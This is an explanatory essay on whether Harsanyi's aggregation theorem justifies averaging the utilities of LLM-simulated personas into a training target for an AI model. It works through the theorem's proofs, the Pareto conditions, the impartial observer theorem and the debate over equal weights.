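# Does Harsanyi's aggregation theorem justify averaging the utilities of simulated people into a target for an AI model?

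## What is a mean-utility target, and why is Harsanyi cited for it?

A utility function gives each possible state of the world a number for how desirable it is. A mean-utility target is a utility function that developers compute by averaging the utilities of many simulated people and then train an AI model to match. Each simulated person, or persona, is a language model prompted to answer as a described person, such as a 43-year-old nurse in Ohio.

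Developers need some such rule because people disagree. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chat assistants, fits one reward score to the choices of many human raters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that when the raters disagree, fitting that score involves aggregating preferences as well as estimation, even if no one intended it to. The mean is one way to aggregate them, and a famous theorem appears to support it. In "Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility" (1955), the economist John Harsanyi showed that if the individuals and the group all obey the standard theory of choice under risk, and the group respects unanimity, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. A mean is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the theorem can look like a proof that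 the mean is the right target.

### Preferences, lotteries and utility

An outcome is a way the world could turn out, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or the arrival of a free kayak. Both examples come from the list of outcomes that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) presented to language models in *Utility Engineering*. A preference ranks outcomes. For example, Ann prefers the fall in poverty to the kayak. Her preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, she prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if, whenever she prefers x to y and y to z, she also prefers x to z. Over a finite list of outcomes, anyone with complete and transitive preferences has a utility function that gives a higher number to whichever of two outcomes they prefer. So far, the numbers represent only the order of the outcomes. For three outcomes, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe Ann's preferences as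 well as 1,000, 2 and 1 do, so an average of such numbers across people would depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers for each person.

Lotteries give the gaps a meaning. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, for instance a 50% chance of a kayak and a 50% chance of ten dollars. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

$$U(L) = \sum_{o} p(o)\,U(o)$$

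Suppose Ann gives a fall in poverty a utility of 1 and a government shutdown a utility of 0. She is indifferent between a national carbon tax for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the fall in poverty and a 30% chance of the shutdown. The tax then has the same utility as the lottery, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. A utility function whose expected value represents a person's preferences over lotteries is called a vNM utility, after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who worked out in the 1940s which preferences have one. The most contested of their conditions is independence, which requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred. If Ann prefers a kayak to ten dollars, for example, she must also prefer a coin flip between the kayak and a horse to a coin flip between the ten dollars and a horse.

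A vNM utility function does not fix where zero sits or how large a unit is. Multiplying the function by a positive number and adding a constant (a positive affine transformation) leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, much as a temperature stays the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Any two vNM functions for the same preferences differ only in this way, a standard result that *Measure of Morality* (2025) restates. If Ann's numbers are multiplied by 10 and raised by 5, the fall in poverty scores 15, the tax 12 and the shutdown 5, and the lottery still comes out level with the tax, since 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12. We therefore cannot tell the two scales apart from Ann's choices. But the mean of Ann's and Ben's utilities depends on the scale, because scaling up one person's utilities gives that person more influence on it. Setting one person's unit against another's requires an interpersonal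 comparison, a judgement such as "the tax matters more to Ann than to Ben".

Economists call respect for unanimity the Pareto principle, and it comes in several strengths. Under Pareto indifference, if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries p and q, so is the group. For example, if neither Ann nor Ben cares whether the kayak is red or blue, the group does not care either. Strong Pareto adds that the group prefers p to q if somebody does and nobody prefers q to p. If Ann wants the library open on Sundays and Ben does not mind, the group wants it open.

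*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) describes a typical way to create a simulated person, or persona. A single prompt gives a language model an instruction to reflect the person's attributes faithfully, a description of the person and a multiple-choice question, and the model picks an answer. A persona panel is a set of personas whose answers are combined. For instance, if four of six simulated Americans choose a carbon tax over a kayak, the tax's vote share is 67%.

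### A simulated citizen assembly

Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, have published a full pipeline from a persona panel to a trained model. Most of their paper is about the preferences that language models already have. They gave 23 models forced choices over 500 outcomes, fitted utilities to the answers, and disliked some of the values they found. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To replace such values with better ones, they simulated a citizen assembly, a body of randomly selected members of the public that deliberates on a contentious issue, and used it as their reference.

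They started with a list of 373 outcomes, which make 69,378 possible pairs. They turned 12,746 of these pairs into questions about which of two states of the world, A or B, the respondent would prefer.

For every question they drew six citizen profiles from the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey. Each profile gives age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state of residence. They then assigned each profile a political party, Democrat or Republican, at random with equal odds. The panel therefore has no independents, and party isn't correlated with age, income or place as it is among actual voters. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, answered as each of the six. The prompt told it to keep to the biases and beliefs of the profile, including accent and word choice. The prompt also steered the two parties unevenly, by telling Democrats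 not to assume far-left ideologies and Republicans not to assume moderate ones.

Each question had its own six personas. Each persona cast one vote, and the vote share became the training target for that question. The personas were selected at random, like the members of a real assembly, but they never deliberated with one another.

In the last step the researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 10,196 of the questions. Where a share p of the personas chose option A, the training loss was

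$$-p \log P(A) - (1-p)\log P(B)$$

with P(A) and P(B) the model's probabilities of answering "A" and "B". This quantity is smallest when the model answers "A" with probability exactly p. A four-to-two vote thus pushes the model towards answering "A" two times in three, where a majority label would push it towards "A" every time. A second term in the loss penalised changes in the model's internal activations on ordinary instruction-following text, so that it would not lose its general abilities.

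On the 2,550 questions that the researchers held back, the model's choice agreed with the personas' majority 73.2% of the time before fine-tuning and 90.6% after it. The gain is real but fairly narrow, because the researchers split the data by question rather than by outcome. Each outcome appears in about 55 training questions on average, so the test mostly covers new pairings of familiar outcomes. Six votes are also a noisy measure of what most personas would choose. If 60% of all possible personas would choose A, a random six would give B the majority 18% of the time and tie another 28%.

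Mazeika and colleagues also report that the model's political bias shrank visibly on a plot that places models and simulated politicians by their utilities over policies, and they read this as evidence that the training generalises. The share of free-form answers in which the model named its own highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. They call the method preliminary.

A model that picks A or B as the panel would may still not act as the panel would want. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered language models, as a reward for good work, outcomes to which the models had assigned high utility. They concluded that coherent preferences in forced choices are no evidence that those preferences motivate a model in other settings. They studied preferences that models report as their own. Preferences that fine-tuning has copied from a panel might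 behave differently, but agreement on held-out pairs cannot show whether they do.

Other work simulates the discussion that the assembly pipeline lacks. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) runs mock assemblies and builds some of its personas from the survey answers of real assembly participants, on the ground that demographics are only a proxy for how differently people argue. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares a simulated deliberation with a real deliberative poll. It finds that success on one of three distinct properties does not guarantee success on the others: having the visible features of deliberation, matching the population's views, and changing one's stance in response to peers.

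Mazeika and colleagues' pipeline averages votes, not the utilities that Harsanyi's theorem is about. The two averages can favor different options when some personas care more than others. Suppose that, on a common scale, five of six personas prefer A to B by one unit and the sixth prefers B to A by ten. A's vote share is 83%, yet its mean utility is lower than B's by (10 − 5)/6, or about 0.83 units. The researchers do not claim to average utilities. They cite Harsanyi for the idea of a utility function and draw on the literature about deliberative democracy for the assembly.

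A mean-utility target is a variant of this pipeline. A developer would ask every persona the same questions, fit a utility function to each persona's answers, and train the model on the average of those functions instead of the vote shares. Mazeika and colleagues already use a suitable fitting method, a Thurstone model, on the models they study. It treats the utility of each outcome as an independent bell curve with its own mean μ and its own variance. The difference in utility between two outcomes x and y then also follows a bell curve, with mean d = μ(x) − μ(y) and a standard deviation s equal to the square root of the sum of the two variances. The probability of choosing x over y is the chance that this difference is positive, which is Φ(d/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the variances held fixed, the more reliably a persona picks x over y, the larger the gap between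 μ(x) and μ(y). The values of μ are fitted utilities, meaning numbers that a statistical model assigns to outcomes based on noisy pairwise choices. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) aim to recover the mean of such utilities over 200 personas.

### How the theorem entered AI alignment

The argument from Harsanyi predates persona panels. Mennen made an early version of it in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Such an AI has to merge everyone's preferences into one utility function. The obvious way is to put the individual functions on an agreed scale and add them up. Many readers disliked that, usually because of "utility monsters", imaginary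 beings who get so much more out of resources than anyone else that maximizing the sum would give them everything.

Mennen argued that readers who dislike summing individual utilities should learn to accept it. He assumed that every person and the AI have vNM utilities, that the AI prefers A to B whenever everybody does, and that there is at least one pair of options on which everybody agrees. It follows that the AI maximises a weighted sum of the individual utilities. An AI built on any other principle could, in some situation, make a choice that is worse for every person. He warned egalitarians in particular that if they add a separate term for equality to the AI's utility function, it may do something that all of humanity rejects.

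One commenter observed that a theorem only moves the disagreement to its premises, and that the post had not stated its premise that the population and its preferences are fixed. Mennen then added it. Another commenter noted that humans are not vNM-rational. The reply was that only a vNM-rational agent has coherent preferences to aggregate, which is a normative claim about what should count as a preference.

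Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, brought the theorem into the technical literature on agents that serve several "principals", who may be people, companies or states. They read Harsanyi's result as implying that the agent should maximise $w^1U^1 + w^2U^2$, which would reduce the question of whose interests come first to a choice of weights. They then show that fixed weights fail when the principals hold different beliefs about the world. Neither they nor Mennen derived equal weights from the theorem, and Mennen concluded only that the theorem holds for some set of weights.

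Equal weights first appear in the more recent papers on reward learning. Aouad and colleagues call the average utility of a population a canonical measure of social welfare and cite Harsanyi as the justification. Their appendix adds a premise absent from the two earlier discussions, that social preferences treat all users symmetrically, and uses it to derive an unweighted sum. Other citations are looser. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) credits Harsanyi with showing that a positive weighted sum is the only acceptable rule, but then adopts a generalised Gini function, which can give the worst-off members of a group extra weight. Those weights change with the utilities at each option, whereas the weights in Harsanyi's sum are fixed, so the theorem does not support the paper's rule.

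Some work on real people's preferences also uses summed utility as an objective. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives alignment methods that maximise utilitarian welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, and tests them on human choices about kidney allocation and food donations, among other things.

Some researchers reject aggregate preferences as a target for AI. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list the satisfaction of aggregate preferences among four assumptions that they find throughout the field. They object that an aggregate of stated preferences may not track people's welfare or what they could accept as legitimate, and they would have stakeholders negotiate the standards for each kind of AI system instead. Harsanyi's theorem does not answer this objection, because it assumes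 that the group's preferences should depend on the individuals' preferences and derives the form of that dependence.

### The argument in steps

Pieced together from these sources and applied to a persona panel, the justification runs as follows.

1. Each persona's preferences over lotteries obey expected utility, so each persona has a vNM utility.
2. The target for the AI model should obey expected utility as well.
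3. The target should respect unanimity among the personas.
4. Therefore, by Harsanyi's theorem, the target is a weighted sum of the personas' vNM utilities.
5. The weights should be equal.
6. Therefore the target is the mean of the personas' utilities.

With equal weights, the sum and the mean rank every lottery alike, because dividing by the number of personas changes only the unit. Harsanyi's theorem proves the step to a weighted sum, so anyone who accepts the three premises above must accept that step. Whether personas obey expected utility is an empirical question about language models that experiments can answer. The other two premises, that the target obeys expected utility and respects unanimity, are claims about how a collective ought to choose. Equal weighting is a claim about fairness, and it has no definite meaning until someone fixes a common unit for the personas' utilities.

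The argument also relies on three assumptions that the list leaves out. It treats a developer's fitted utilities as vNM utilities, although the developer may have obtained them without asking about any lotteries. It assumes that the personas agree on how likely each outcome is, which is the condition at issue in Critch and Russell's objection. Finally, it substitutes the outputs of a language model for Harsanyi's individuals, who had welfare of their own, and requires the target to follow agreement among those outputs as it would follow agreement among people.

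## What does the theorem prove, and how?

Economists call the result behind the fourth step the social aggregation theorem. Its proofs are short, and they show how much a developer can conclude from it.

### The statement

Weymark (1994), in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem with Alternative Pareto Principles*, sets out the original version. Take a finite list of outcomes and consider every lottery over them, with probabilities that everyone accepts. Each of n individuals has preferences over these lotteries that obey expected utility, so each has a vNM utility, U₁ to Uₙ. The group has preferences over the same lotteries, which also obey expected utility, and W is its vNM utility. Pareto indifference is the only link between the group and the individuals. It follows that there are numbers w₁ to wₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

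$$W(p) = w_1U_1(p) + \dots + w_nU_n(p) + b$$

The w's are the weights, and the constant b affects no choice.

The converse also holds. If two lotteries have the same expected utility for each individual, any weighted sum gives them the same value, so every weighted sum satisfies Pareto indifference. The theorem therefore allows any choice of weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) starts from Harsanyi's result and adds axioms because that result does not identify the weights.

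The theorem takes the group's utility function W as given, along with the individuals' utilities, and does not derive W from them. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, calls it a single-profile result because it concerns one fixed set of individual preferences and one fixed group preference. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, point out that it does not require the weights to stay the same when the individuals' preferences change. A developer who replaced one persona panel with another could therefore change all the weights and still satisfy every premise.

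### A worked example

Suppose a panel has two personas, Ann and Ben, and a town has four options. Ann wants the library open on Sundays, Ben wants a skate park, and each would benefit somewhat from a small community hall.

| Outcome | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Group utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| x: the library opens on Sundays | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| y: the town builds a skate park | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| o: nothing changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
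| z: the town builds a small hall | 0.4 | 0.4 | ? |

The group utilities of x, y and o are given. It may look as if the developer is still free to choose a value for the hall, but the premises have already fixed it. Consider a lottery with a 40% chance of the library, a 40% chance of the skate park and a 20% chance of no change. Ann's expected utility is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4, and by the same sum Ben's is also 0.4. Both personas are therefore indifferent between this lottery and the hall. By Pareto indifference the group is indifferent too, and since the group obeys expected utility,

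$$W(z) = 0.4 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 1.2$$

If the developer chose 1.5 instead, perhaps because the hall serves both personas equally, the group would prefer the hall to the lottery even though neither Ann nor Ben does.

We can work out the weights from the other rows. Moving from no change to the library raises Ann's utility by 1, leaves Ben's unchanged and raises the group's by 2, so Ann's weight is 2. By the same reasoning, the skate park row shows that Ben's weight is 1. The formula then gives the hall a group utility of 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.2, as before.

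The method also works when no lottery over the other three outcomes matches the hall exactly. Suppose both personas gave the hall a utility of 0.6. No such lottery gives both of them 0.6, because their expected utilities from it never add up to more than 1. But a coin flip between the library and the skate park gives each of them 0.5, and so does a five-in-six chance of the hall with no change otherwise. The coin flip has a group utility of 1.5, so five-sixths of W(z) must equal 1.5, and W(z) is 1.8. The formula gives the same value, since 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.8.

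### The proof

Coulhon and Mongin give a proof that generalises this example. It begins by replacing each lottery p with the list of its expected utilities for the n individuals:

$$U(p) = (U_1(p), \dots, U_n(p))$$

The hall becomes the point (0.4, 0.4). We call the set of all such points K. In the example, K is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the hall lies inside it. Under expected utility, mixing two lotteries mixes their points in the same proportions. If one lottery lands on a and another on a′, a coin flip between them lands halfway between a and a′, and other odds land proportionally along the line between them. So K is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

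Pareto indifference now means that any two lotteries that map to the same point in K have the same group utility, so W(p) = F(U(p)) for some function F on K.

F preserves mixtures as well. Let p land on a and q on a′, and mix them with probabilities t and 1 − t. Then

$$F(ta + (1-t)a') = W(tp + (1-t)q) = tW(p) + (1-t)W(q) = tF(a) + (1-t)F(a')$$

The first equality holds because the mixed lottery lands on the mixed point, and the second because the group obeys expected utility.

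It remains to show that a function which preserves mixtures on a convex set is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. Choose a point c in the interior of K (or, if K is flat, in the interior of the flat region it fills). Let G(v) = F(c + v) − F(c), which is the change in group utility when the point moves from c by v. Because F preserves mixtures, half the movement brings half the change, and in general G(tv) = tG(v) for any t between 0 and 1. This lets us extend G to movements of any length by scaling. The movement u + v is twice the midpoint of u and v, so

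$$G(u+v) = 2\,G\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}u + \tfrac{1}{2}v\right) = G(u) + G(v)$$

A function that respects both scaling and addition is linear, which means it multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number and adds up the results. These numbers are the weights. In the example, F(a₁, a₂) = 2a₁ + a₂, so the weights are 2 and 1.

*Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) adapts a geometric proof for a finite list of outcomes from a 1992 paper by the economist Peter Hammond. Each utility function is a column of numbers, one per outcome. The group's column equals a combination of the individuals' columns and a constant column, plus a leftover r that is at right angles to all of them. Since r is at right angles to the constant column, its entries add up to zero, so adding a small multiple εr to the lottery that gives every outcome the same chance just moves probability between outcomes. This changes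 no individual's expected utility, because r is at right angles to each of their columns, but it raises the group's by ε times the squared length of r. Pareto indifference requires the group's expected utility to stay the same too, so r must be zero, and the group's column is a weighted sum of the individuals' columns plus a constant.

In the example, the only transfers that leave both Ann and Ben indifferent move probability between the hall and the other three outcomes in the proportions 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The group must also be indifferent to these transfers, which means that W(z) = 1.2.

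### What each Pareto condition adds

The conditions so far allow negative weights. A group whose utility is the individuals' total multiplied by −1 satisfies Pareto indifference, yet it would always choose the option with the lowest total utility. To exclude it, we need a condition about preference as well as indifference. In *A note on affine aggregation*, De Meyer and Mongin (1995) work out what each of the usual conditions implies.

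| Condition | What it requires | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | If everyone is indifferent between p and q, so is the group | Any sign |
| Pareto weak preference | If everyone finds p at least as good as q, so does the group | Can be chosen non-negative |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers p to q, so does the group | Non-negative and not all zero, provided everyone has the same strict preference on at least one pair |
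| Strong Pareto | Pareto indifference, plus: if nobody prefers q and somebody prefers p, the group prefers p | Can be chosen strictly positive |

Without its proviso, weak Pareto may never apply. If Ann and Ben have opposite preferences, no lottery is better than another for both of them. The group could then ignore them and rank outcomes by the colour of a kayak that neither cares about, and its utility would not be a weighted sum of theirs. Or suppose that Ben is indifferent between all outcomes and the group's utility is minus Ann's. Pareto indifference holds, and so does weak Pareto, because Ben never strictly prefers anything. But Ann's weight is −1. One persona with no preferences is therefore enough to stop weak Pareto from applying to a whole panel. Strong Pareto would still require the group to follow Ann's preferences, because Ben is indifferent. Mennen's assumption that everybody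 agrees on at least one pair of options supplies the proviso.

To prove that the weights are positive under strong Pareto, De Meyer and Mongin take any two lotteries, p and q, and list the change in group utility from q to p, followed by the change for each individual: (ΔW, ΔU₁, …, ΔUₙ). These lists and all their multiples form a linear space, V. Strong Pareto implies that if group utility does not rise and no individual's utility falls in a member of V, then all its entries are zero.

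Now take the slice of the forbidden region where the sizes of the entries add up to 1. The slice is convex, closed and bounded, and V misses it. The separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result in geometry, then provides numbers v₀ to vₙ such that the sum

$$v_0\,\Delta W + v_1\,\Delta U_1 + \dots + v_n\,\Delta U_n$$

is larger at every point of the slice than at any point of V. But V contains every multiple of each of its points. If the sum were not zero somewhere in V, scaling that point up or down would make it as large as we like. So the sum is zero throughout V and positive throughout the slice.

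The slice contains the point where only the group's utility changes, falling by 1. The sum there is −v₀, so v₀ is negative. The slice also contains, for each individual, the point where only that individual's utility changes, rising by 1. The sum there is that person's v, which must be positive. Since the sum is zero for every real pair of lotteries, dividing by −v₀ gives

$$\Delta W = \frac{v_1}{-v_0}\,\Delta U_1 + \dots + \frac{v_n}{-v_0}\,\Delta U_n$$

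and each fraction is a strictly positive weight. For Ann and Ben, the numbers −1, 2 and 1 do the job. Under Pareto weak preference the forbidden region is smaller, because the group's utility may stay put when someone gains. The same argument then shows only that the weights are not negative.

### When are the weights unique?

In the example it was easy to find Ann's weight because the library affected only her. Economists call the general version of this condition independent prospects: for each individual, there are two lotteries between which that individual has a preference while everybody else is indifferent. If p and q are such a pair for individual i, all the other terms in the sum cancel and

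$$w_i = \frac{W(p) - W(q)}{U_i(p) - U_i(q)}$$

With W and the individual utilities held fixed, that leaves one possible value for each weight. Pivato words this slightly differently in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, calling the weights unique up to a common rescaling because the unit of W is arbitrary. For Ann and Ben, the ratio of 2 to 1 is fixed as long as nobody rescales either persona's utility.

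Coulhon and Mongin prove that independent prospects holds exactly when no individual's utility equals a weighted sum of the others' utilities plus a constant. For example, if Ann and her twin have the same utility function U, a group utility of 3U can be written as 1 × U + 2 × U or as 4 × U − 1 × U. Strong Pareto guarantees that at least one list of positive weights fits, but other lists may fit equally well.

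Large persona panels cannot satisfy the condition, because at most m − 1 utility functions over a list of m outcomes can be independent in this sense. On Mazeika and colleagues' list of 373 outcomes, the weights in a mean-utility target would not be unique if the panel had more than 372 personas.

With a large panel, it can also happen that Pareto indifference places no constraint on the group's utility function. Add a third persona, Cal, who gives the hall a utility of 1 and the other three outcomes 0. Ann and Ben are still indifferent between the hall and the 40-40-20 lottery, but Cal prefers the hall, so unanimous indifference no longer determines the hall's value. The group's utility is now 2U₁ + U₂ + cU₃, with c as Cal's weight, so W(z) = 1.2 + c. Under Pareto indifference W(z) can be any number, and under strong Pareto it can be any number above 1.2. If a fourth persona, Dee, dislikes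 the hall as much as Cal likes it, W(z) can be any number even under strong Pareto, because every value can be reached with some set of positive weights.

The same thing happens on a realistic scale. With 372 independent utility functions over 373 outcomes, no two different lotteries leave every persona indifferent, and every possible function on the outcomes is a weighted sum of the personas' utilities plus a constant. Utilities estimated from noisy answers will almost always be independent, up to that limit of 372. Only strong Pareto then restricts the target, and it does so only where the personas agree. So requiring the target to be a weighted sum restricts it a lot for two people choosing between four options, but can restrict it very little for a large, varied panel. If the personas all prefer less poverty to more, the target must too. The theorem restricts the target much less on the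 questions that divide them, which are the ones that lead developers to average.

### Repairs to Harsanyi's proof

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) note in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Harsanyi's premise in 1955 was Pareto indifference, so the weights in his conclusion could be positive, negative or zero. In a footnote, he suggested adding a strong version of the condition.

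Harsanyi's result is more secure than his own proof of it. Coulhon and Mongin find the 1955 argument indefinite and identify a technical mistake in the 1977 version. There Harsanyi considers multiplying every utility by a negative number, which is valid only after shifting the origin to an interior point of K, as the proof above does with c.

In 1983 the philosopher Michael Resnik found a more substantial gap. Harsanyi had relied on an unstated assumption, roughly that individuals' outcomes can be freely recombined. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make the same assumption openly because it allows an intuitive proof. Suppose the town could have both the library hours and the skate park. A coin flip between both projects and neither gives Ann and Ben each an even chance of getting what they want. So does a coin flip between the library alone and the skate park alone. Both personas are indifferent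 between the two coin flips, so the group is too, and the value of both projects together must be 2 + 1 = 3. The values add because Ann and Ben each consider only their own chances and do not mind whether they get what they want together or separately.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend the recombination assumption by arguing that ethical theory may consider merely possible situations. A developer with a fixed list of outcomes has less freedom. For example, a fall in global poverty happens to everyone at once, so no outcome on the list has it happen to Ann while something else happens to Ben. The proofs by Coulhon and Mongin and by Hänni avoid recombination by using only lotteries over outcomes already on the list, but the weights may then not be unique.

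Other authors established the signs of the weights. De Meyer and Mongin credit Fishburn's 1984 paper, *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem*, with showing that Pareto weak preference yields non-negative weights. Weymark covered weak Pareto in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and the Weak Pareto Principle* (1993) and strong Pareto in a 1994 paper, both for finite lists of outcomes. De Meyer and Mongin removed that restriction, since their argument requires only a convex set of utility points. They also defended Harsanyi's belief that strong Pareto ensures positive weights even when some utilities depend on others, which Coulhon and Mongin had rejected as false. The separation argument shows that a list of positive weights always exists, although other lists may fit too.

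### The impartial observer theorem

Harsanyi had a second theorem that also concludes with a sum of utilities, and Mongin (1994) complains that some readers do not distinguish the two. Confusing them is especially tempting here because the second theorem gives each person's utility equal weight, as an average does.

Harsanyi sketched the idea in 1953, returned to it in 1955 and gave it the form of a theorem in 1977. It concerns an observer who has to judge between social policies without knowing whose life he will lead. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state it with three premises. The observer obeys expected utility when choosing between lotteries over positions such as "being Ann, with Ann's preferences, when the library opens on Sundays". One policy is better than another if the observer would prefer it given an equal chance of being each of the n people.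 And when the observer imagines being a particular person, he ranks lotteries as that person does, which Harsanyi called the principle of acceptance. It follows that

$$W(p) = \frac{1}{n}\big(U_1(p) + \dots + U_n(p)\big)$$

for some choice of vNM utilities for the individuals. The fraction 1/n is the observer's chance of being each person. As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) set out, acceptance carries the ethical load in this theorem that the Pareto principle carries in the aggregation theorem.

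However, the utilities in the formula are on the observer's scale, not scales the individuals chose. Suppose the observer assigns 4 to being Ann with the library open, 2 to being Ben with a skate park, and 0 to being either of them when nothing changes. With an even chance of being Ann or Ben, the library is worth (4 + 0)/2 = 2, the skate park (0 + 2)/2 = 1, and the hall (1.6 + 0.8)/2 = 1.2. These are the group utilities in the earlier table, where Ann's weight was twice Ben's. Ann still counts double when the chances are equal because the observer has judged that the library matters twice as much to her as the skate park does to Ben.

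Harsanyi thought that the observer theorem was more informative about the nature of morality, and that the aggregation theorem had the advantage of premises that were "almost trivial". The observer theorem's premises are more demanding. John Rawls objected to treating ignorance of one's identity as an equal-chance lottery. Mongin and Pivato add that some of a person's preferences may be inaccessible to anyone else, however empathetic, and that an observer who has set aside all of his own preferences may no longer be anyone in particular. In one respect, though, the observer theorem requires less. As long as the observer obeys expected utility, a version of the result holds for outcomes that are certain, even if the individuals violate it.

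A persona panel looks more like Harsanyi's observer than like his society, because one language model takes each person's place in turn and the mean weights each person by 1/n. But the principle of acceptance then becomes a factual claim that the model, when prompted to answer as a nurse in Ohio, ranks lotteries as she would. The observer also has to compare being Ann with the library against being Ben with the skate park. Choices that each persona makes from its own point of view don't provide that comparison, however many are collected.

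## Does the theorem call for equal weights?

The theorem does not call for equal weights, because any positive weights satisfy Harsanyi's premises, including strong Pareto. Whether a target's weights count as equal depends on the units chosen for each persona's utility.

### Rescaling a persona changes the mean

Suppose Ann gives the library (x) a utility of 1 and the skate park (y) a utility of 0, while Ben gives the library 0 and the skate park 0.6. The library's mean utility is 0.5 and the skate park's is 0.3, so a mean-utility target ranks the library higher. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 10/3 doesn't change his preferences, but it raises his utility for the skate park to 2 and the skate park's mean to 1, so the target now ranks the skate park higher.

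Weights can absorb such a change. For any positive number a,

$$w_iU_i = \frac{w_i}{a}\,(aU_i)$$

so a persona with utilities ten times as large and a tenth of the weight has the same influence. In the earlier example of the small hall, Ann's weight was 2 and Ben's was 1. If we double Ann's utilities, the weights become 1 and 1, and the same target is now a plain sum. We can do this with any list of positive weights. Every target that obeys expected utility and strong Pareto is therefore the mean of the personas' utilities on some choice of scales. Calling a target "the mean" says nothing about it until someone has fixed the scales on other grounds.

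Harsanyi acknowledged in 1955 that the weights need not be equal and that each observer would use his own. In later work he chose each individual's vNM utility function so that the weights would be equal. Mongin and Pivato call this step trivial, say that no assumption of the theorem justifies it, and regret that he gave up his earlier view.

### Sen's objection

The economist Amartya Sen raised a further objection in 1986. He argued that a derivation of utilitarianism should determine the weights independently of the utilities they apply to. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't do this, because it lets the weights change with the profile, which is the list of the individuals' utility functions. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, quotes Sen's objection and tries to answer it.

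A developer who dislikes carbon taxes could give double weight to every persona that ranks a carbon tax last. For any one panel, the target is a weighted sum with positive weights, and it satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises. But if Ann comes to rank the tax last, her preferences about libraries and skate parks also count double. D'Aspremont and Mongin point out in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that a formula whose weights are functions of the utilities is not a utilitarian rule.

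The developer can't fix this by requiring the target to treat all personas alike. That requirement means the target stays the same if Ann and Ben swap utility functions. But the swap creates a different profile, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't link the targets for different profiles. Mongin concludes that a symmetry requirement on a single profile could hold only by chance.

### Mongin's theorem about many profiles

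Mongin's reply is to prove a theorem about rules instead of single targets. A rule takes any profile of utility functions and returns a group preference over lotteries. He assumes the following:

1. The rule works for every possible profile of vNM utility functions, and there are at least three outcomes.
2. The group preference always obeys expected utility.
3. Pareto indifference holds in every profile.
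4. If two profiles assign the same utilities to p and the same utilities to q, the group ranks p and q the same way in both. This is a version of a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is unrelated to the independence axiom of expected utility.

The group utility is therefore a weighted sum with the same weights in every profile. The weights are unique, except that they can all be multiplied by the same positive number. With strong Pareto, they are all positive.

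An example shows how the fourth condition links the group's rankings in different profiles. In one profile, the library gives Ann 1 and Ben 0, written (1, 0), and the skate park gives (0, 1). In a second, a bus lane gives (1, 0) and a swimming pool (0, 1). In a third, the library and the bus lane both give (1, 0), and the skate park and the pool both give (0, 1). By Pareto indifference, the group is indifferent in the third profile between the library and the bus lane, and between the skate park and the pool. It must therefore rank the library against the skate park there just as it ranks the bus lane against the pool. By the fourth condition, it ranks each pair the same way in that pair's original profile, so its ranking of the library and the skate park in the first profile matches its ranking of the bus lane and the pool in the second.

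So the group's ranking of two options can't depend on their names or on the rest of the profile. The rule is therefore a single ranking of points such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Because this ranking obeys expected utility, a weighted sum represents it, and because there is only one ranking, there is only one set of weights. The developer who doubles the weight of tax opponents violates the fourth condition, because when Ann changes her mind about the tax, the group's ranking of the library and the skate park may change even though their utilities stay the same.

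It now makes sense to add a symmetry condition called anonymity, which requires the group preference to stay the same when individuals swap utility functions. If Ann's weight were 2 and Ben's 1, the group would prefer the library, at (1, 0), to the skate park, at (0, 1). If Ann and Ben swapped utility functions, the library would be at (0, 1) and the skate park at (1, 0), so the group would prefer the skate park. Anonymity rules out this reversal, so the weights must be equal.

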